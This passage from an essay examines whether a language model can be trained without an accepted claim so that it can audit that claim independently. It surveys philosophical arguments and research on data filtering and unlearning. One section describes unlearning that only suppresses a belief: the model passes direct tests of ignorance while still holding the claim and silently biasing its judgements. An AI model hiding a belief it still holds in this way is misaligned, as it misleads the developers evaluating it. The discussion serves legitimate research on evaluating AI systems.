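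In *Formulating Independence*, Christensen therefore proposes keeping the evidence but setting aside a line of reasoning from it to the conclusion. In the main example, a reliable source tells Alicia that exactly one of Karla and Kayla has a May birthday, and that either Kayla has one or the twins Layla and Lola both do. Alicia works out that if Karla has a May birthday, Layla does too, and becomes 99% confident of this. She then learns that somebody has slipped her a drug. People who take it feel clear-headed, but 30% of their confident answers to such puzzles are wrong.

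Alicia's logic was in fact perfect, but she should still lower her confidence to about 70%. She can't argue that her premises imply her conclusion and that the drug therefore didn't affect her, because that argument repeats the reasoning the drug may have impaired. She can still use the fact that she reached a confident answer from those premises as evidence, much as an engineer uses a reading from a gauge with a known error rate.

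For a developer, this supports keeping the death rates and removing the inference the field drew from them. It also shows that the auditor's users need similar questions with checkable answers to estimate how often it is wrong. The 70% comes from Alicia's record on other birthday puzzles whose answers somebody could check, and without those puzzles she would have no error rate to apply.

Christensen also considers a dispute in which nobody can list the evidence. Dora thinks volcanoes killed the dinosaurs and Esa thinks a meteor did, and the relevant facts are scattered across geology, biology, astronomy and archaeology. Christensen suggests that Dora set aside the direct bearing of all her evidence on the question and ask how often people with her training and diligence get such questions right. Dora can do this without specifying which facts count as evidence, but a developer has to decide,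 document by document, what to delete.

### Jennifer Lopez, and Ann and Beth

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, asks when setting beliefs aside works. Suppose someone knows the singer Jennifer Lopez both from meeting her and from tabloid reports. That person can sensibly say what they think of Lopez apart from the tabloids, because the tabloids' influence on their beliefs is relatively self-contained. But if the same person sets aside the beliefs that humans have bodies and that the Earth exists, there is no answer to how likely it is that Lopez dated Ben Affleck, because too many of their other beliefs depend on those two.

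Elga's harder case concerns Ann and Beth, friends at opposite ends of politics who disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They have also discussed whether humans have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and whether rights belong in a correct theory of ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these questions. So even when Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she expects Beth to be wrong about it, and Elga concludes that Ann need not give Beth's view the same weight as her own.

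Elga then considers the objection that Ann assumes she is right about the neighbouring questions when she marks Beth down for disagreeing with her on them. On this view, Ann should treat the whole cluster as one question and set all of it aside, which would leave her no grounds for marking Beth down. Elga replies that once Ann has set aside that much, there is no fact about what she thinks of Beth's judgement. Ann may still admire Beth's mathematics or film criticism, but she uses her moral outlook to decide whether those talents predict good moral judgement.

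The objection is serious for an audit. If a field accepts C by mistake, it may have made related mistakes nearby, and an auditor that keeps all the neighbouring beliefs will tend to find C plausible because of them. Elga is right that setting aside more beliefs leaves less to judge with, but his reply seems too strong. Christensen points out that Ann still knows Beth to be intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments. Ann's reason to compromise also seems to weaken gradually as the disagreement widens, whereas a fact about her opinion would have to disappear at some particular point. Elga accepts that if they agreed on most of politics, and disagreed only about abortion and a few closely related questions, Ann might have to give Beth's view a lot of weight.

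Christensen's own account handles the gradual change better. It compares two rules:

- Give way to the other person *unless* undisputed grounds show that you are the better judge.
- Give way *to the extent that* undisputed grounds show the other person to be as good a judge as you.

Suppose a man in a tinfoil hat reports that Elvis has appeared in his waffle, and he disputes nearly everything you believe, so almost no undisputed grounds remain. You would then have to give way to him under the first rule but not under the second, which Christensen prefers.

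If that is right, removing a large cluster of beliefs makes the auditor a worse judge and gives people less reason to listen to it. An auditor that lacks a single claim can earn trust by scoring well on neighbouring questions, but if it lacks the whole of ethics, there are no neighbouring questions left to test it on. A profession that ignored its dissent would then be following a reasonable rule.

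Ann may have no determinate opinion of Beth once she has set aside the cluster, but a language model always assigns some probability to each possible answer. Its answer would probably depend on which debates the developer chose to remove. A model that has lost the debates about souls but kept those about infants might side with Ann, and a model that has lost the debates about infants but kept those about souls might side with Beth.

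### Moral verdicts as data

An epidemiologist who stops believing that smoking causes lung cancer can still count the deaths. Ethics has much less evidence of this kind. The American philosopher John Rawls held that moral theory starts from *considered judgments*, which people reach confidently, calmly and without a personal stake, such as the judgment that slavery is unjust. These judgments serve as data, but people may revise them. People look for principles that fit the judgments, change whichever judgments or principles seem weakest, and continue until the two agree. Rawls called the result *reflective equilibrium*.

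In *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, Koon (2021) makes the stronger claim that gut reactions and intuitions about particular cases and general principles are the basic evidence in ethics, and that without them no moral belief would have any justification.

This makes premise 3 of the pessimistic argument much harder to escape. In epidemiology, a developer can delete a health warning as a trace of belief and keep a count of deaths as evidence. In ethics, though, a record that nearly everyone, after careful thought, finds it wrong to torture a dog is a trace of belief, and on Rawls's or Koon's account it is also evidence. The ratio used earlier to tell the two apart doesn't help much, because it requires an estimate of how often people would reach that verdict if it were false. Nobody can make that estimate without a view on how well moral intuition tracks moral truth.

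How much this matters depends on the size of C. Suppose C is the claim that farming animals for food is permissible, which most societies accept. A developer could remove discussion of farming and meat but keep people's verdicts about cruelty to pets, about pain, and about how to treat infants, who cannot reason about morality either. An auditor could argue from these to a conclusion about farming, much as philosophers on both sides already do. Some leakage seems unavoidable, since recipes and leather shoes also suggest that people accept C. But the remaining verdicts can largely substitute for the missing ones, as cholera did for smoking. If C were the claim that pain is bad, very few other verdicts would be independent of it.

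The replacement verdicts may share the fault, though. Farming animals could have led people to think that animal pain matters less. The philosopher Sharon Street raises the more general worry that if something has distorted our most basic moral beliefs, reasoning from them will only pass the distortion on. *Evolutionary Debunking of Moral Realism* (Vavova, 2014) gives Joshua Greene's summary of this worry, "garbage in, garbage out", and replies that the worry is right only if we cannot take any basic moral beliefs for granted.

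### Vavova's dilemma and Koon's reply

Street worries that our moral beliefs are probably mistaken, because natural selection favoured those that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not they were true. Philosophers call this an *evolutionary debunking argument* and usually use it against moral realism, the view that moral truths do not depend on what anybody thinks.

Vavova contrasts a sceptic, who points out that your senses could be deceiving you, with an optometrist, whose test results suggest that you are colour-blind. A debunker, like the optometrist, has to provide evidence of error. So does an auditor, since members of a profession learn nothing from being told that they could be wrong. A colour-blind patient can also check individual judgements against labelled cards, but in ethics people have to write the labels using the judgement they want to check.

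Vavova, in *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, argues that debunkers cannot get their evidence of error from a neutral position. Their argument needs a premise that Vavova calls *Gap*: the true moral beliefs and the beliefs that help people survive are not the same. Selection also shaped our beliefs about cliffs and tigers, but nobody debunks those, because true beliefs about cliffs keep people alive. That leads to a dilemma:

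- If we may rely on some moral beliefs, even just the belief that pain is bad, we can see where evolution pushed us in the right direction. It made us avoid pain, and pain is bad. We can then use the beliefs we have kept to correct others.
- If we may not rely on any, morality could be about anything, including throwing ourselves off cliffs. We then have no reason to accept Gap, and so no evidence that we are mistaken.

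Vavova compares the second case to being shown two sealed boxes and asked how likely they are to hold the same sort of thing. Someone who knows nothing about the contents of either box cannot answer. If a developer removed all of an auditor's moral beliefs, the auditor would be in the same position, because it would not know what a moral error looks like.

Koon answers with a story in which a physicist hands Pete a clicking black box and tells him it detects morphic resonance fields, which Pete has never heard of. Pete calls the number stamped on the bottom and learns that a factory built the box as a metronome and threw it out because it could not keep time. Pete should now stop trusting it to detect the fields, although he still has no idea what they are. Koon explains that things made for one purpose are useless for most others. A heart, for example, pumps blood well but cannot do arithmetic.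 If selection gave us moral instincts to make us cooperate, we shouldn't expect them to detect mind-independent moral truths too.

Koon (2024), in *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking*, adds an argument from chance. Chimpanzees and bonobos share 99.6% of their genes, yet chimpanzees are violent and dominated by males, while bonobos are far more peaceful and dominated by coalitions of females. One explanation is that chimpanzees had to compete with gorillas for food on their side of the Congo River and bonobos did not. If competition with a few thousand gorillas could make that much difference, small accidents could have given humans very different moral instincts. Koon likens forming moral beliefs this way to choosing them by roulette.

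Koon seems right that people can learn they are unreliable about a subject without knowing anything about it. But the roulette argument has a limit. Vavova discusses drawing a name from a hat that contains all 45 US presidents to decide who was the nineteenth. Each name is equally likely to be drawn, so the chance of being right is 1/45, or about 2%, whoever the nineteenth was. If a process instead produces one particular answer 95% of the time, it is right 95% of the time if that answer is true, and at most 5% of the time if it is false. Nobody can tell which is the case without a view about the subject.

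So the roulette argument works for moral beliefs that evolution could easily have made different. Koon concedes that a few could not easily have been different, including the tendency to see one's own pain as bad, which selection would favour in almost any conditions. That is very close to the belief Vavova needs in order to start correcting the others. (The metronome argument would still count against it.)

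Once Pete has heard about the metronome, he should have no opinion about morphic resonance fields, and Koon thinks that a realist who accepts the debunking argument should likewise have no opinion about morality. So although the two philosophers disagree, both accounts imply that an auditor without any moral beliefs cannot say whether C is true. At best it could investigate how people came to accept C and find that the process was unreliable. That would be worth knowing, but somebody would first have to tell the auditor that people accept C, so C would no longer be withheld.

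Koon also allows that a person may need basic concepts such as permission and obligation even to understand that their moral judgement is unreliable. Koon argues that these concepts need not be set aside, because philosophers with opposed moral theories share them. A developer could perhaps teach them through the rules of chess and parking regulations, which permit and forbid many acts but contain few moral verdicts. The auditor would then understand the question about farming animals but would still need some moral starting points to answer it.

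### An AI that has never read about consciousness

Consciousness here means having experiences, such as feeling pain rather than only reacting to damage. The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner have proposed an AI Consciousness Test that depends on withholding. According to FQxI's *Susan Schneider's Artificial Consciousness Test Featured in Vox*, they assume that anyone who has had experiences can easily grasp certain questions, and that a system without any will get them wrong. An examiner asks the AI these questions.

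A system trained on enough human writing could pass a test for consciousness by imitation. *The Functionalist Case for Machine Consciousness* describes Schneider's remedy of keeping the AI "boxed in" during development, without access to information about consciousness or mental phenomena. Language models are trained on an enormous amount of writing about both, so they do not meet this condition. In *Which AI's Might be Conscious, and Why it Matters*, Schneider holds that models like ChatGPT are not conscious, but that some other existing systems are serious contenders.

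A machine's talk about its inner life counts as evidence in the same way as an auditor's endorsement of C. An imitator would probably talk like this whether or not it was conscious, so a conscious machine is about as likely to do so as an unconscious one. Boxing in is an attempt to make an unconscious machine less likely to talk like this.

Udell and Schwitzgebel (2021), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, object that the test has an "audience problem". People want such a test because they worry that a machine's architecture might let it behave as if it were conscious when it is not, but they should suspect the same of a machine that passes. Suppose, with invented percentages, that one of them thinks a boxed-in machine would talk about an inner life 50% of the time if it were conscious and 45% if it were not. The ratio of the two figures is about 1.1, so the withholding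 has achieved almost nothing. Someone who puts the second figure at 5% gets a ratio of 10. In their popular version of the argument, *This Test for Machine Consciousness Has an Audience Problem*, they doubt that many researchers have just the right kind of worry to justify using the test.

That audience may be larger now, because the obvious worry about a language model is that it copies what people write, and boxing in addresses that worry. *AI and Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel, 2026) has a chapter on the mimicry argument against AI consciousness. The objection still applies to people who doubt that any computer could be conscious, since no result would persuade them.

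### Whether ordinary words already contain the idea

A developer could start by deleting every document that contains "consciousness", "sentience" or "qualia" (philosophers' term for the felt qualities of experience, such as the blueness of blue). The remaining text would still include sentences like "the stick looks bent in the water but isn't", "my knee hurts more at night" and "she was only pretending to be asleep". A model could learn from enough of these sentences that things can seem different from how they are, that people know about their own pains in a way others do not, and that behaviour can hide what someone feels. Together, these points make up most of the philosophical idea of consciousness. Models can already infer a censored fact from scattered hints, though unreliably, and Wu and colleagues' models picked up a belief about the self from replies that rarely mentioned it.

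A wider filter would also remove the ingredients. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) considers what would remain if a developer removed all such content, a question raised by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The list of material to remove quickly grows to include any mention of thinking, understanding, reasoning and perception, and the paper eventually concludes that the more human parts of the data seem necessary. Deleting every such mention would remove most fiction and much of medicine and everyday conversation. The resulting model might not understand the examiner's questions, so its failure to answer them would mean little.

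The paper also suggests learning from WikiBERT, a model trained mainly on Wikipedia, which gave a plain factual answer when asked whether anyone survived the Titanic. This is weak evidence about withholding, because Wikipedia has long articles on consciousness.

Two other papers from 2026 bear on how far the words can be separated from the rest, although both used models that had already read about consciousness. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, co-written with Anthropic's model Claude, examined 115 models, many of them trained by their developers to deny having experiences. The models most prone to denial avoided the vocabulary of consciousness but still turned to related themes, such as erasure and in-between spaces. The paper takes this as evidence that the training suppressed the labels but not the underlying attraction to the subject. The models may instead have been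 drawing on science fiction, in which machines often face erasure.

*Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) uses 3,096 prompts with replies that either affirmed or denied that the model was conscious. The researchers used 2,472 of these pairs to find a direction in the model's internal activity that separates the two kinds of reply, and the other 624 to check it. They report that inducing models to assert their own consciousness also restores human beliefs and values. If so, a claim about consciousness is connected to much else inside a model, and removing it could change the model's views on apparently unrelated matters. But the direction might represent something broader, such as answering in the character of a human being, in which case the result would be weaker evidence about consciousness in particular.

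### Attempts to build such a system

At least one person has set out to train a model of this kind. *Pretraining an LLM without mentions of consciousness* is a plan, described on the forum LessWrong, to train models of about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on FineWeb, a large collection of web text, after removing documents related to consciousness. The organiser worries that after a positive result somebody will search the filtered text and find documents that the filter missed, and plans to release all the datasets and saved versions of the models. One commenter asks how the project defines consciousness, and points out that dogs and cats fail the mirror test for self-recognition, though most people consider them conscious. The definition affects what gets removed, since a filter built around self-recognition would leave in a great deal of text about pain.

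Even with a perfect filter for explicit mentions, the result would be hard to interpret. A model might talk about an inner life because it had assembled the idea from ordinary words, or fail to do so because it lacked the ability to express it. It would help to withhold a second abstract idea of similar difficulty but unrelated to experience, such as inflation, while leaving in all the ordinary talk of prices. If the model worked out inflation for itself, it could have worked out consciousness in the same way without being conscious. If it worked out neither, its failure to mention consciousness would show little. Reinventing consciousness but not inflation would be more informative, because that would suggest a source other than the text. Even then, one comparison would not be enough, since people talk about their feelings far more than about the general level of prices.

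*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) avoids human text almost entirely. It proposes placing AI agents with minimal prior language in an environment where they must communicate to complete tasks, so that they develop their own system of symbols. Researchers can then look for structures relevant to consciousness, and these cannot have come from human writing. The paper takes no position on whether the agents experience anything. This approach comes closest to complete ignorance of C. However, asking the agents Schneider and Turner's questions would require translating the agents' symbols, and a human translator could easily read the idea of consciousness into them.

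### Telling a clean case from a hopeless one

When a developer removes the tabloids or the claim about smoking, exactly what they remove mostly affects the auditor's starting probability. Suppose two auditors with slightly different gaps initially give C probabilities of 10% and 30%. After both read two independent studies, each favouring C by a factor of 9, they end at 90% and 97%. More studies would bring them closer.

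In Ann's case, the choice also affects how much the evidence counts. Suppose two auditors both give a moral claim a probability of 20%. One has kept the belief that careful people's moral reactions are a good guide, and counts each of two such reactions as a factor of 9. The other has lost that belief and counts each as a factor of 1. The first ends at 95% and the second stays at 20%. Two more reactions would take the first to 99.9% and still leave the second at 20%. The audience problem has the same structure, because people who disagree about how well an unconscious machine could talk about experience will not come to agree by listening to it talk. (All the percentages are again invented.)

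This suggests an addition to the earlier check, in which the developer builds several auditors and removes C from each in a different way. The developer can give them all the same evidence, a little at a time. If their verdicts converge, the cluster was separable enough for an audit, although the auditors could still share a mistake that came from something they all kept. If the verdicts still differ however much evidence the auditors read, the developer has probably removed part of what they need to weigh it. The developer can then restore beliefs until the verdicts converge, starting with the least controversial, such as that pain is bad. The auditor can't independently check the restored beliefs, so they would need a separate audit, if one is possible.

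## What it costs to remove a claim from a language model

To build several auditors with different beliefs removed, a developer must be able to remove a chosen belief from a language model. Researchers have tried this mostly for other reasons, such as stopping models from helping with biological weapons or reciting song lyrics. They usually try to remove a whole topic rather than one claim, but they have measured what else the models lose.

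Techniques for removing a claim from a language model treat the same text very differently. Suppose a textbook page teaches odds ratios with a study in which 90 of 100 lung cancer patients smoked, compared with 50 of 100 other patients. The page works out the ratio and ends with "we now know that smoking causes lung cancer". An auditor needs the arithmetic and could use the counts, but should not see the last sentence.

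### Dropping whole documents

A developer can search the training text for documents about an unwanted subject and delete them before training starts. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) did this for the biology behind biological weapons. The researchers compiled a list of 6,178 technical terms and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. Their strict filter deleted all the flagged documents, which made up 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. A less strict version sent the flagged documents from the final phase to a second program, which kept about half of them. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on each version of the text.

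On multiple-choice questions about the target biology, the unfiltered model scored 43.0% and the strictly filtered one 35.4%. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the other options, which gives away fewer clues, they scored 36.3% and 24.4%, the latter no better than guessing among four answers. Filtering reduced general knowledge only slightly. On MMLU, a test of 57 school and university subjects, the unfiltered model scored 44.9%, the strictly filtered one 43.2% and the gently filtered one 44.8%.

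An average over 57 subjects can hide damage to the ones nearest the deleted text. If a model lost 10 points in each of the four subjects closest to biology and nothing elsewhere, a simple average would fall by only 0.7 points. O'Brien and colleagues limit their claim of no net damage to abilities outside biology, but an auditor mostly needs the abilities close to what the developer deleted.

The word list was also imprecise. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, it flagged 98% of the target documents, but 56% of the documents it flagged were about something else. A similar list for smoking would flag the textbook page, so the developer would lose the arithmetic and the counts along with C, and it would also flag the tables of deaths among smokers. The auditor could still learn odds ratios from pages about other diseases, but it would have no substitute for the tables.

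The developer could give the auditor those tables during the audit. O'Brien and colleagues tested something similar with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Their filtered models did well when they could read the abstract, so they could use information about a subject they had not learned in training. But the questions were meant to be trivial for anyone with the abstract, and finding an answer in a passage is much easier than judging whether the passage is right.

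### Masking words and passages

A developer can also keep a document in the training data but filter parts of it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to teach models biology but not medicine. They trained a small program to label each token as medical or not, and treated the medical tokens in one of two ways. With *loss masking*, the model reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. With *removal*, a blank marker replaces each medical token, so the model never sees the original.

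Removing individual tokens instead of whole documents discards much less unrelated text. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical, so deleting them would have removed about as much non-medical text as medical text. It would also have left a lot of medical text in the other documents, because about 77% of all documents contained some medical tokens.

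Rathi and Radford trained models with between 3% and 50% of tokens filtered out. Among models equally bad at predicting medical text, those trained on token-filtered text were better at predicting biology papers than those trained on document-filtered text. At the largest size, 1.8 billion parameters, token filtering made a model as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering.

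Token filtering lowered scores on two medical exams to about chance. It slightly lowered scores on questions in biology, the adjacent field, and had no effect on other sciences or the humanities. When the researchers filtered more aggressively, the models got worse at everything.

The textbook page remains quite useful for training. If the labelling program marks only the last sentence, the model can learn the arithmetic from the rest of the page. Even if the program marks every mention of lung cancer, the model can still learn odds ratios from "90 of 100 [blank] patients smoked". With loss masking, however, the model still reads the last sentence while it learns to predict the text that follows. If the next page begins "this is why doctors urge their patients to quit", the model can learn C from that.

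Rathi and Radford's sample answers to one question suggest that this risk is real. They chose not to count epidemiology and public health as medicine, so their models resemble an auditor that keeps epidemiology but loses clinical knowledge. When asked whether lung cancer can be cured, the model trained with loss masking listed the possible causes as "smoking, smoking, or a lung cancer". The model trained with removal recommended regular lung cleaning and keeping the lungs out of sunlight.

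The first of these models retained C but almost nothing else about lung cancer, which is about the worst result an audit could have. The evidence is only one answer, and C may have come from the epidemiology that the researchers kept or from masked text that the model could still read. But it shows that a filter can remove most of a topic and leave its best-known claim.

### Confining knowledge to removable parts of the network

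Both kinds of filtering depend on accurate labels. Even Rathi and Radford's best labelling program disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens, and adding a few more errors made the filtering much less effective. *Beyond Data Filtering* describes a technique that tolerates mistakes better. It keeps all the text but steers the unwanted knowledge into a part of the network that the developer can later switch off:

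1. Before training, the developer reserves a small share of the units in each layer for the unwanted subject.
2. When the model trains on text labelled as the unwanted subject, only the reserved units change.
3. When it trains on text labelled as safe, the reserved units are off, so the other units learn to work without them.
4. When it trains on unlabelled text, all the units can change.
5. After training, the developer sets the reserved units to zero.

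The researchers first tested the technique by trying to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. When they left some Spanish stories unlabelled, ordinary filtering quickly became ineffective because the model learned Spanish from the stories the filter missed. The new technique lost effectiveness more slowly because even unlabelled Spanish mostly changed the reserved units. However, it left the model's English somewhat worse than filtering did.

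They then removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia, and compared the result with two filters. One deleted only biology articles. The other also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, which removes more of the hidden biology but damages the model's knowledge of those fields. At any given level of performance in those fields, the new technique left the model knowing less biology than either filter did. Training on general knowledge was 6% slower, which seems a modest slowdown.

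If the developer labels the textbook page as unwanted, the model stores its lesson on odds ratios in the reserved units, and loses the lesson along with C when the developer switches those units off. If the developer leaves the page unlabelled, the model might store C in the reserved units and the lesson elsewhere, as it mostly did with unlabelled Spanish. I wouldn't count on this, because Spanish and English share few words, whereas the sentences that teach odds ratios and the one that states C are about the same patients.

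Localisation also helps measure competence loss. Switching the network's reserved units on or off gives two auditors from a single training run, so chance differences between runs cannot explain a difference in their scores.

### Unlearning after training

Training from scratch is expensive, so many researchers start with a finished model and try to make it forget. The ideal result would be a model that nobody could distinguish from one trained without the unwanted text. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, call this *exact* unlearning, and explain that most methods settle for making a weighted sum of two penalties small:

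$$J = \lambda_f L_f + \lambda_r L_r$$

Here $L_f$ is high when the model retains what it should forget, $L_r$ is high when the model does badly on text it should handle as before, and the two weights set how much each term matters. The developer chooses the collection of text used for each term. The developer of an auditor would want plenty of epidemiology in the collection for $L_r$, because the formula does not protect a skill that neither collection exercises.

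The crudest method is to run training backwards on the unwanted text, so that the model gets worse at predicting it. Doing this with the textbook page would make the model worse at predicting every word on it, including the steps of the calculation.

Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, use the model's own knowledge to decide what to change. They ask how likely the model would be to continue a text in a certain way if an expert had written it, and how likely if a novice had. They then train the model towards the probabilities

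$$P_{\text{erased}}(x) \propto P(x)\left(\frac{P(x \mid \text{novice})}{P(x \mid \text{expert})}\right)^{\eta}$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the change. Words that an expert and a novice would use equally often keep their relative probabilities, so the arithmetic on the textbook page should suffer less than it would from backwards training.

The measured damage varies a lot between methods and between models, so a developer can't predict it from the method alone. Gandikota and colleagues removed knowledge about biological weapons from Llama 3 8B, an open model. Its score on questions about the subject fell from 71.2% to 33.3%, where chance is 25%, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 62.1% to 57.2%. On the larger Qwen2.5 32B, the same method lowered the weapons score from 82.7% to 33.1% and MMLU by 2.4 points. An older method called RMU scrambles a model's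 internal activity when it processes text about the subject. On Llama 3 8B, RMU lowered the weapons score only to 49.4% and cut MMLU to 40.1%. On a different model, Zephyr 7B, it brought the weapons score down to 30.5% and lowered MMLU by only one point.

These methods have a problem that matters more for an audit than for weapons. Suppose the model is completing the sentence "The main cause of lung cancer is", and gives "smoking" 60% and "air pollution" 40%. Writing as an expert it would give 90% and 10%, and writing as a novice 30% and 70%. With $\eta = 1$, the new weights are

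$$0.6 \times \frac{0.3}{0.9} = 0.2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.4 \times \frac{0.7}{0.1} = 2.8$$

so "smoking" ends up with 0.2/3, or about 7%. (The percentages are made up.) That is far below the novice's 30%. The model has learned to avoid C, which is different from not knowing it.

A developer who only wants a model to keep quiet about weapons would be satisfied if it avoided the subject. But an auditor that avoids the withheld conclusion, C, is as useless as one that always agrees with the field. Training a model to write like a novice could also remove some of the competence the audit needs, since a novice would presumably be bad at reading a cohort study.

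### From a whole topic to one claim

Most of these experiments removed a whole topic. Removing a single claim requires deleting less text, which should do less damage to everything else, but it is harder in other ways.

A topic filter only has to recognise the subject. Removing C is harder because a page that argues for C, a page that argues against it and a table of deaths all contain words like "smoking" and "lung cancer", and only the parts that present C as settled should be withheld from the auditor. A classifier for this would have to recognise what a passage assumes, which none of the filters above is designed to do.

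Removing a claim C also puts material much closer to the target at risk than removing a whole field does. Researchers who remove medicine check for damage in biology, but for C the most valuable adjacent material is the evidence for and against it, which a topic filter would delete. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models could still tell medical text from other text almost as well as an unfiltered model, but were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. Removing a topic therefore blurs the kind of distinctions within a field that an auditor of one claim in that field would need.

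C may also be too widespread to filter out. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, and fails for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. An accepted conclusion is precise but appears in a great many documents, so we can't reliably predict from either case whether filtering would remove it.

Finally, it is harder to tell whether a single claim has been removed than whether a topic has. Researchers who remove a topic can average over hundreds of questions, whereas a developer who removes C has only one question, in different wordings. O'Brien and colleagues found that three models could all answer 32% of the public biology questions correctly from the answer options alone. If the developer's question has a similar flaw, the removal will look as if it failed even when it worked.

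### How much text supports a single fact

Oji and colleagues' experiment with 500 facts is the closest to what a developer would do. Cutting only the Persian sentences that contained both halves of a fact left the model with many correct answers. Some could have come from the English text it had learned earlier, which the researchers did not alter. To separate the two sources, Oji and colleagues looked at the questions that each model got wrong in English, where English could hardly have helped:

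| Persian training text | Share of text removed | Correct in Persian | Correct in Persian when wrong in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0% | 46.6% | 32.1% |
| Without sentences that contain both halves of a fact | 0.6% | 40.0% | 30.1% |
| Without any sentence that names the subject | 8.5% | 32.4% | 24.4% |
| With neutral sentences in place of those naming the subject | 8.1% | 28.0% | 19.7% |
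| Without random sentences that name no subject or object | 7.8% | 47.2% | 30.1% |
| None (English only) | – | 26.0% | 24.1% |

In the last column, cutting the sentences that stated the facts barely lowered the score. Cutting every sentence about the subjects lowered it to that of a model that had never been trained on Persian. The random cut, which was almost as large, had little effect.

Clearing the residue meant removing nearly 14 times as much text as cutting only the sentences that stated the facts. The amount per subject was still small, since the 8.5% covered 437 subjects, or about 0.02% of the text for each. A developer could therefore remove every sentence about smoking with little loss of general ability. But those sentences include the death counts, the case-control studies and the arguments about Fisher's hidden gene, so removing them to keep the auditor ignorant of C would also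 remove most of what it needs to judge C.

Facts also leaked from the English text into the model's Persian answers. Of the facts that the model knew in English, it got 39.9% right in Persian even when no Persian sentence had mentioned the subject, compared with 27.5% for the English-only model. This rate was 41.5% for world-famous subjects and 25.0% for Persian subjects that seldom appear in English. An accepted scientific conclusion is famous nearly everywhere, so a developer who filters only the English text should expect the model to learn C from text in other languages.

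For the row with neutral sentences, Oji and colleagues replaced the deleted sentences with bland ones that named the subject but stated no relevant fact, hoping to keep the names familiar to the model. The model did worse than when they only deleted the sentences, perhaps because the repetitive filler gave it a shallow idea of each subject or encouraged it to reproduce the filler. A developer who rewrites smoking examples to be about cholera should write varied, informative passages, since pasting "cholera" into a template could do more harm than deleting the examples.

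### Scientific claims are harder to forget than simple facts

A scientific claim has conditions, several lines of support and consequences for other claims, whereas a fact such as where Einstein died only links a person to a place and can be worded in a few ways. *Can Large Language Models Truly Forget Scientific Claims?* (ICML 2026) introduces SciUnlearn, a benchmark that tests whether models can forget scientific claims. Such forgetting would be useful because a trained model keeps what it learned even after journals retract papers or later studies overturn results. The paper reports that existing unlearning methods suppress scientific claims on the surface without removing them, and concludes that claims are fundamentally harder to unlearn than ordinary facts.

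A suppressed belief may be worse in an auditor than an open one. Xu and colleagues distinguish blocking an answer from removing the influence of what the model learned, and note that a refusal to answer does not show removal. An auditor that still holds C but no longer states it could pass a direct test of ignorance and then find every objection to C unconvincing during the audit, and the developer would have no obvious sign of the problem.

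### Deciding what to forget

Every unlearning method needs a collection of text to unlearn, and most experiments supply one. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) tests unlearning when that text must first be found. Its benchmark, CleanSlate, covers 4,616 hit songs and 50 books. Each test begins with a request that a model stop reciting 50 of these works. A search program looks for the relevant passages in the training text, and an unlearning method then works on the passages found. The model should stop reciting the 50 works but still be able to recite the others, answer questions about the content of all of them, and do mathematics and other tasks as before.

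The relevant text was widely scattered. For the song "Never Gonna Give You Up", the researchers found matching phrases in at least 147 documents, including computer code, a newspaper report about a flash mob, and a restaurant review that worked the chorus into a description of a sandwich. Some matches were older than the work itself. About a fifth of a recent song by The Weeknd overlapped with text from before its release, because the song quotes a poem from 1910. Claims have forerunners too. People were calling cigarettes "coffin nails" in the nineteenth century, long before epidemiologists studied them.

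Unlearning with passages from an ordinary keyword search was weak and indiscriminate. Across six models, it removed an average of 21% of the requested passages that the models could previously recite, and 23% of the passages that nobody had asked to remove. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 29% and 51%. Average scores fell by only about one point on questions about the works and about half a point on tests of general ability, though one model lost 11 points on a mathematics test.

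Jha and colleagues then skipped the search and gave the unlearning method the exact passages they would use to grade it. This suppressed the requested passages almost completely, but it also suppressed other passages and substantially damaged general abilities in some models. Across all the combinations of search and unlearning method they tried, strong suppression always came with substantial damage to the other works.

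Reciting lyrics differs from believing a claim, and the small losses on factual questions suggest that a model can forget exact wording without forgetting much content. That is reassuring for a publisher, but an auditor's developer needs the content gone. C also has no fixed wording to search for, so searching is probably harder for claims than for songs. Even a perfect search may not prevent the damage.

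### Inference from scattered hints

Removing every statement of C from the training data would still leave hints from which a model could infer it. In Treutlein and colleagues' *Connecting the Dots*, a model worked out that an unnamed city was Paris after training on documents that each gave only the city's distance from one known city. It could sometimes also answer questions about the city's country, without seeing the distances again or writing out any reasoning. In another task, each document reported a single toss of a coin, and the model could later say whether the coin was biased.

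In later work, Rathi and Radford cite this ability as a reason to worry about loss masking, which leaves the unwanted words in the text the model reads. Jha and colleagues similarly cite a finding that models can complete a text word for word even after researchers have removed every exact match from the training data. Treutlein and colleagues found the ability stronger in GPT-4 than in the earlier GPT-3.5, so a developer should expect it to grow.

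The coin example is a good model of re-derivation. If an auditor reads thousands of separate medical histories and concludes that smokers get lung cancer more often, it has done what the developer wants. The same ability causes leakage when the documents record what people believe, so weakening it to prevent leakage would also weaken re-derivation. The developer therefore has to separate hints that come from evidence from hints that come from people's beliefs, and three kinds of leak are easy to miss.

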